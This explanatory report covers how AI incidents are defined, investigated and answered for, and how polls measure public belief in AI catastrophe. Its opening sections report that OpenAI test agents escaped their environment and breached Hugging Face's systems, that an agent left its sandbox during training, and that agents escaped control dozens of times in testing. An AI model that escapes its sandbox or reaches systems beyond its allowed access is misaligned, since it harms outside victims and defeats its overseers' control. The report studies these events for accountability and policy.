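# Public views of catastrophic AI risk, and who investigates, stops and answers for AI incidents

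## AI incidents, catastrophic risk and the parties involved

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does. Some incidents are frauds and accidents on a familiar scale, while others suggest a risk of much larger harm, including a loss of human control over AI systems. China, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report certain incidents, and several US states have taken an AI developer to court. In democracies, elected politicians write such laws, so public beliefs about the worst AI could do have some influence on those laws.

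In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

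### Incidents and near misses

AI incidents include misuse of the technology as well as malfunctions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes among its cases a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI, and an AI system's accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

Experts disagree about whether an event that causes no harm counts as an AI incident. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for events that actually harm health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard", a term that covers near misses. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events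 and near misses. This wider definition is arguably better for prevention. For example, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent reached the internet on 26 May 2026 from an environment that should have blocked access. OpenAI lists no outside damage from that connection, which makes it a near miss. About six weeks later, agents again found a way onto the internet, and this time they went on to Hugging Face.

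The choice of definition also changes how many incidents are counted, possibly by a great deal. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI has similar ratios. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general refers to 80 known incidents, a count that could easily mislead. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under the OECD's definition, an unknown share of them would be hazards rather than incidents.

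### Catastrophic and existential risk

US laws on advanced AI give "catastrophic risk" a technical definition, with a threshold that many readers will find low. The template is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. One example is a model that could attack a hospital network unsupervised,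 where equipment failure could kill more than 50 patients.

The definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so ten thousand small frauds that together cost $1 billion would probably fall outside it, whereas Perset and Aranda allow for a series of minor events that adds up to a serious one. The actual effects of the Hugging Face breach came nowhere near the threshold. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The legal definition concerns risk, however, so it also matters whether the conduct revealed a *risk* of something far worse.

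Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. One example is a world in which AI systems run the armed forces, communications and power supply, and no person or government can switch them off or replace them. Writers often blur the line between catastrophic and existential risk. *Message Incoming*, a 2024 proposal by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues for a US incident-reporting office, lists the misuse of AI to advance weapons of mass destruction as a "possibly existential" harm. Most such attacks would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors would still decide what came next. An event that kills 60 people meets California's threshold for catastrophic risk without threatening the species, so a pollster or politician who uses the word "catastrophe" may mean something far short of extinction.

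### Developers, and harm before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53 defines it as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous year. A company can work out in advance whether a threshold of this kind applies to it, but the threshold measures danger only indirectly. California's legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

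Legal duties often depend on which stage a model has reached. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Internal deployment is a company's own use or testing of a model that it has not released to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as making a working system available only inside the organisation that built it. Public release makes the model available to outsiders. In practice the stages overlap, because a company may keep training a model that its staff already use, and may use that model to help build the next one.

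Even public officials confuse these stages. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a Pennsylvania Attorney General press release about a demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026. OpenAI says the model behind most of the breach was an internal research model that it never meant to release. The difference matters legally because SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer "deploys" a new model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. A lawyer who relies on the word "released" may look for a report that OpenAI was not required to publish for that model.

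A model that no customer can use may still be dangerous because of how it is configured and what it can access, according to Kwon and Casper. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read proprietary code, change experimental code or launch training runs. There is a reasonable case for this, because the users are known employees and the company controls the environment. But the control may fail, as it did in July 2026, or an employee may use the system to cause harm. A thief may also copy the weights, so *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from the nonprofit evaluator METR, recommends securing them and testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Some harms can occur without a dramatic failure, and Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes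 copyright simply by training on protected material.

Outsiders also have difficulty seeing any of this. An internal system doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does, unless its effects reach beyond the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds the concern that the most advanced systems will be at work inside the companies that develop them before anyone else has them.

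### The parties after an incident

| Party | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sets its limits | OpenAI |
| Deploying organisation | Puts the model to work in a product or process | A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model |
| User | Gives the system its task | A customer of that bank |
| Victim | Suffers the harm | Hugging Face |
| Outside evaluator | Examines a model or an incident independently | METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour in the July breach |
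| Regulator | Receives reports and supervises companies | California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives and reviews incident reports |
| Prosecutor or attorney general | Brings criminal charges, or sues on behalf of the state | Rob Bonta, California's attorney general |
| Court | Decides whether someone broke the law, and what follows | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Legislature | Creates the duties and the powers to enforce them | The California Legislature, which passed SB 53 |

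One organisation can hold several of these positions. In the July breach, OpenAI was the developer, the deploying organisation and the user. In other cases, the developer, the user and the victims are different parties. For example, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

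Victims who never used the system may not know whose system harmed them, and even customers seldom report problems to the authorities. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that relies on reports from the public will therefore miss many incidents.

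### Three meanings of answering for an incident

When people demand that a company "answer for" an incident, they may want an explanation, a correction or a penalty. The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. It helps to distinguish consequences that correct a fault from those that penalise the actor for it.

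OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published their own. OpenAI has also announced corrections, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. California's lawsuit is asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

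These aims can conflict. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June 2026, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An investigator trying to prevent a repeat needs those employees to say candidly what they saw and why it did not worry them. If they could lose their jobs over their answers, or if the answers could be used as evidence against their employer, they have a strong reason to say less. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems in general rarely pursue both learning and punishment, because companies will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it.

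US aviation separates accident investigation from decisions about liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find facts, not to determine liability or blame, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*. Companies may take part, but their representatives must certify on the NTSB's form that they are not there to prepare for litigation. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of court, as AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* explains. Factual information from an investigation may still eventually reach a courtroom, according to the NTSB's form.

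Protecting people who report incidents does not always persuade them to report. Wei and Heim report that aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs and whose reports the aviation regulator mostly cannot use for enforcement, has received over two million reports since 1975. But a similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. The threat of consequences can also be useful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability.

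California's case against OpenAI has no such separation. The complaint relies on the company's own published findings and on what it told the attorney general about its 80-odd losses of control, of which it had made only 27 public, according to the complaint. Other developers may conclude that being candid exposes them to legal action. But the attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, so it is unclear how much of this information the company volunteered. And if a state ignored such admissions, developers would have little reason to fear the next breach.

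### The order of tasks, and the place of public opinion

Someone must first notice that an incident has happened, and it may not be the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. Whoever notices must then report the incident to people with the authority to act. Investigators establish what happened and why, and the company or a government stops or restricts the system. The next step is to trace responsibility by working out whose decisions contributed to the harm. Finally, regulators and courts impose consequences for those decisions.

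This order shows which steps depend on which, more than when they happen. Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, and a court can do little with a cause that investigators never found. But a company often has to stop a system before an investigation is done, then use the findings to decide whether it can safely start again. Noticing a problem also doesn't always lead to a prompt stop. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox (the isolated computing environment for a test) during a training run, but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

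Public opinion matters both when lawmakers create powers over AI and when officials use them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first broad AI safety bill in 2024 as too burdensome for developers, then signed SB 53 a year later, after a group of experts made recommendations. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, note that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore sued under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No statute required him to sue, and California's voters elect their attorney general.

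Public opinion did not necessarily produce either the act or the lawsuit. Newsom said he issued the veto because of the burden on companies, and legislators also hear from developers, experts and a federal government that favours light regulation. A majority that wants strict rules may still have little influence if few of its members would change their vote over them. Pollsters use the term "salience" for how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from what they believe about it.

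## Measuring what the public believes about AI catastrophe

In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI that high, which is roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, 5% or 6% ranked AI that high, so voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

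In surveys on AI risk, pollsters measure at least five things: whether people think of AI unprompted, how likely they say a catastrophe is, how concerned they are, where they rank AI among other threats, and how much the issue matters to them politically. Pollsters mostly ask about human extinction, so their results give little direct evidence of what people think about the smaller catastrophes that US laws define.

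### Unprompted awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of these risks, has surveyed people five times since December 2022 to see whether they name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It recruits 300 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asks them to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is considered too vague. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, which followed a summer of news about rogue AI agents.

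This method doesn't suggest the answer to respondents, but it probably understates how many have heard the argument. Someone who takes AI risk seriously may still name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as their three. Critics raised this objection to the December 2025 results and added that a list of three doesn't measure how likely a person thinks each event is. The Existential Risk Observatory accepted both points but doubted that either had much effect. It also admits that some respondents contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and trusts the upward trend more than any single percentage.

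Britons seem more likely to choose AI as a probable cause of extinction when a survey lists it as an option. In a larger British survey in the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. In 2023, when YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI.

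Climate change scored 38% on YouGov's list, 20 points lower than in the open question, perhaps because people who saw the list tended to pick only two items. That drop makes AI's higher score on the list more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the risk plausible only once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it unaided but fear looking silly. A pollster who wants both figures should ask the open question first, because seeing the list would influence the answers. The list is still useful for tracking change over time. In 2016, only 5% of Britons picked AI or robots from it, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

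### Stated probability

When a poll asks for a probability, the headline figure depends heavily on which average the pollster reports. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 usable responses, it estimated that US adults' mean answer was 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer about 1%.

All three figures can describe the same people. Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80%. The most common answer is 1%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 15%. The mean is about 26%, because a few high answers pull it up. If Americans answered this way, campaigners and sceptics could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them, either an average one-in-four chance of extinction or a most common answer of 1%. Rethink Priorities recommends showing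 the whole distribution, which makes such selective reporting harder.

Some people also give a probability that doesn't reflect a belief. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked for probabilities too, and many respondents gave a figure, sometimes a high one, even if they showed no sign of seeing AI as an extinction risk. Others may hide their concern, which Rethink Priorities tested for in an earlier poll by asking what percentage of other Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. A few respondents may have hidden their own view, or people may just overestimate how worried others are.

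Answers given in words can also be hard to interpret. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo, and most of them thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least one in ten respondents must have called both likely. The two beliefs are compatible, since a system less intelligent than humans could still do enormous damage, but it seems more likely that many people agreed with each statement without considering the other.

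Labels such as "moderate risk" are also hard to interpret. In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) combines these groups to report that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity. That is a fair use of "could", but this majority may well include both people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who put the chance at 5% and call it moderate.

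### Concern

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. YouGov is an exception, having repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023). That November, the share was 43% of 1,989 adults. It fell to 39% in YouGov (2024) and to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 45% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

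Concern in spring 2026 was therefore about the same as three years earlier, even though unprompted awareness doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. One possible reason is that many people who didn't think of AI on their own were already willing to call it concerning when a pollster brought it up.

YouGov's newest survey, from September 2026, found that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44% (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the same month. But in Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side said that AI would almost certainly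 destroy humanity.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023) noted that a respondent might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious. When it asked people in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, an estimated 72% said only a little or not at all. A finding that 45% of the public is concerned about extinction therefore doesn't show that nearly half the electorate is alarmed.

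Naming a threat also appears to raise concern about it. In a second survey in April 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should be at least as concerned about it ending from any cause.

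The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% six months earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to be concerned about than AI causing the end of the human race. In addition, 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among YouGov's respondents who expressed a view, 55% were concerned. Some of the remaining gap may be a real change after the July breach and the warnings that followed it, but measuring that change would require asking the same question at both times.

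Broader questions about AI are even weaker evidence of what people believe about catastrophe. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of 3,488 US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% more excited than concerned. The concerned respondents may have been thinking of jobs, schools or fake videos. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. The figures on weapons and oversight would be more useful to an official planning for catastrophes short of extinction.

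### Ranking and salience

In April 2023, one in ten Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction on its list, including an alien invasion. Asking people to choose between threats reduces the effect of those who are concerned about almost everything. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction, 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Two months earlier, 43% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

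But when people can pick only three threats, whether they pick AI depends partly on how much they worry about the others. In the August survey 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. This doesn't necessarily mean Republicans feared it more, because 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. A war or a pandemic could also lower AI's ranking without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pollsters can avoid this by having respondents rate each threat separately, in random order, though ratings don't force respondents to prioritize.

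Salience questions compare AI with other political issues, not with other causes of death. The Argument's 6% is useful to a politician deciding what to campaign on. But because respondents can name only two issues, a voter who ranks AI third is counted the same as one who has never thought about it. A pollster should also ask how much a candidate's position on AI would affect the respondent's vote.

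Low salience is also a poor predictor of how much an issue will matter to voters later. Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022.

### A worked example from April 2023

In April 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult US citizens and Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults about AI and extinction. The share of the public that appeared to take the risk seriously ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on the question.

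| View that respondents expressed | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
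| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 46% |

A person with consistent views can count as worried in some of these rows but not others. For example, someone might think nuclear war is the most likely way for humanity to end, but that AI is somewhat likely to end it in a century or two if nuclear war doesn't. This person belongs in the 44%, and probably in the 46%, but not in the 4%, the 9% or the 22%.

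The figures from 4% to 22% come from the same respondents and questionnaire, so only the question changed. The jump from 22% to 44% is harder to attribute to the question alone, because YouGov used a different panel and scale, with "somewhat likely" where Rethink Priorities had "moderately likely". Dropping the time limit probably explains a good part of the jump.

Some changes that look important make little difference. YouGov's first poll that month asked about concern after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people. For its second poll, YouGov removed that introduction, began with questions about extinction in general, and let respondents say it was impossible for AI to end the human race. The total was again 46%. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster should randomly assign respondents to different versions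 within one survey, as YouGov did with a question about pausing AI development. The groups then differ only by chance and in the wording they read.

### What the margin of error leaves out

A poll's published margin of error covers only the chance variation in who was sampled. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 24% of 300 people who named AI in December 2025, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300), or 4.8 percentage points, and for the 27% of 3,008 voters in The Argument's poll it is 1.6 points.

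The difference between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because chance affects both. The rise in unprompted awareness from 24% to 34% has a margin of about 7 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The rise from 12% to 15% between 2023 and 2024 has a margin of 5 to 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

These are minimum figures, because real samples need weighting. If too few young men answer, the pollster counts each one who did as more than one person, so the result depends more on a few people. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey of 1,099 people, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 5. YouGov reports a margin of 3.8 points, while the simple formula gives about 3. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a margin of about 3.5 points for a survey of 1,320 adults on AI, while the formula gives 2.7. After weighting, its sample is about as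 informative as a simple random sample of 790.

Margins of sampling error don't include the effect of question wording. In Rethink Priorities' survey of 2,444 people, answers to two questions about AI and extinction differed by 18 points, although sampling error for a group that size is at most about 2 points. Surveying ten times as many people would have reduced the sampling error but not the gap between the answers.

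The formula also assumes that everyone in the population had an equal chance of selection. YouGov draws its samples from a panel of people who volunteered to take surveys, and Prolific's participants are volunteers too. Rethink Priorities corrects for this with a statistical model that estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and applies those patterns to the known make-up of the US population. The model can't correct for differences it leaves out, such as an unusual interest in technology.

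That could matter a good deal for surveys about AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If frequent users took the place of non-users for 10 of every 100 respondents, a panel would overstate concern by 2.6 points, however large the sample. A panel may have this problem if its members report much heavier AI use than respondents to other surveys of the same population. Pew surveys people by phone as well as online to reduce a related problem, the absence of people who are offline. Until June 2024, it ran its panel surveys entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to adults without internet at home.

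### The public and the people who build AI

In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared the public's median estimate of 15% with a median of around 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers. That would make the public somewhat more pessimistic, but the comparison is not fair because the two groups were not asked the same question. The result also depends on which experts one chooses, since prominent individuals gave estimates from about 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to more than 90% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk). The researchers' answers are at least three years old, and AI has changed so much since then that they are a weak guide to what researchers believe in late 2026.

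Experience of the technology industry in general seems to make little difference to people's concern. YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in it were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. The question did not mention AI. The industry is also a very broad category. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 15% of respondents said they had worked in it, and few of them are likely to have trained an AI model. In a sample of 1,100, 15% is about 165 people, so the margin of error for this group is at least 7 points.

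In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI could kill everyone, The Blaze reported. Their warnings are evidence that some people with inside knowledge take the risk seriously. They don't show how common that view is among their colleagues, because the people who speak out are self-selected and those who disagree have less reason to speak publicly. A company could find out by anonymously surveying all its staff with a question pollsters have already asked the public, and publishing the response rate with the results.

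## What changes public concern, and what people want done

Many people who say that AI might end humanity don't treat it as a political priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which aims to help campaigners mobilise the public, offers three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no link between extinction and their own lives. The paper acknowledges that all three come from research on other subjects and that it has no direct experimental evidence about AI.

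### Three proposed barriers

The first explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and dismiss the message. However, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a well-known experiment from this literature in many laboratories and did not find the effect. The theory also fits poorly with nuclear war, which Americans readily pick as a likely cause of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, with changing opinion and policy. They attribute this exception to Hiroshima and living memories of the Second World War, but that explanation relies on personal connection rather than fear of death.

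There is much better evidence that people, including educated people who know about the bias, misjudge exponential growth. If a capability doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Someone who expects it to gain only as much in each later six months as it did in the first would predict elevenfold growth, and might therefore think that dangerous AI is much further away. But this bias mainly helps explain why people doubt the risk. It doesn't explain why people who already think extinction is likely give it a low priority, unless they also think it is distant.

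The lack of a personal link has the most support of the three, though it is indirect. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several prominent warnings. But searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Still, a personal link is not enough. According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of Americans feared in June that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. In The Argument's survey a few days earlier, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. In focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which may partly explain the difference.

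Some people may also feel powerless. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One interview can't show how common this feeling is. A pollster could find out by asking people who think extinction is likely whether they think anything they did would make a difference.

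### Which messages mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one that would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most persuasive more often than as the least.

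Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, and children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. For a campaigner concerned with catastrophes short of extinction, the gap between weapons and existential risk may matter most, because help with such weapons is one of the dangers California's law covers.

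The scores show only how the messages compare with one another. They don't measure the percentage of people who would act after reading a message, so two messages with very different scores could both move almost nobody. Respondents also only said what would make them act. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero.

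A real incident may make the larger risks more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the Hugging Face breach instead, and participants stopped dismissing future risks as scaremongering. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

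### The Harvard event

A longer argument about extinction can change minds, at least in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people completed surveys both before and after the event, estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming outsiders did little to impede AI companies.

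| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The rise from 93% to 96% is a difference of two people.

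AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although their question didn't include the assumption about outsiders. People who go to an evening talk with that title are not typical, so the 70% is useless for estimating what the public would think after hearing the same case. The change is less affected by who attended, since Kestin and Soares compared each person's answer with their earlier one, but people who chose to come may have been easier to persuade. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey ended that evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

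Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. If talk of death made people defensive, some newcomers should have lowered their estimates, though the people most inclined to avoid the subject probably didn't take part.

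### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, and people remained much more concerned about immediate harms. Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of that argument, in which worry about one danger displaces worry about the other.

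Critics can reply that their argument was about institutions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that doomsday talk lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill, even if individuals can worry about two harms at once. Showing headlines to individuals can't test this argument. Testing it would take evidence on whether warnings about extinction change how legislators, funders and newsrooms divide their time and money.

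Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will draw attention to catastrophic risks too. It could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against those risks. They admit that the response could equally stop at age limits for chatbots.

### Opinion after the July 2026 breach

The breach appears to have had little effect on general opinion about AI. Most participants in Engagious's groups had not heard of it. In a poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A poll of that size would probably have shown a rise of more than a few points, unless concern had fallen earlier in the year and then recovered. Quinnipiac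 University Poll found in September that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

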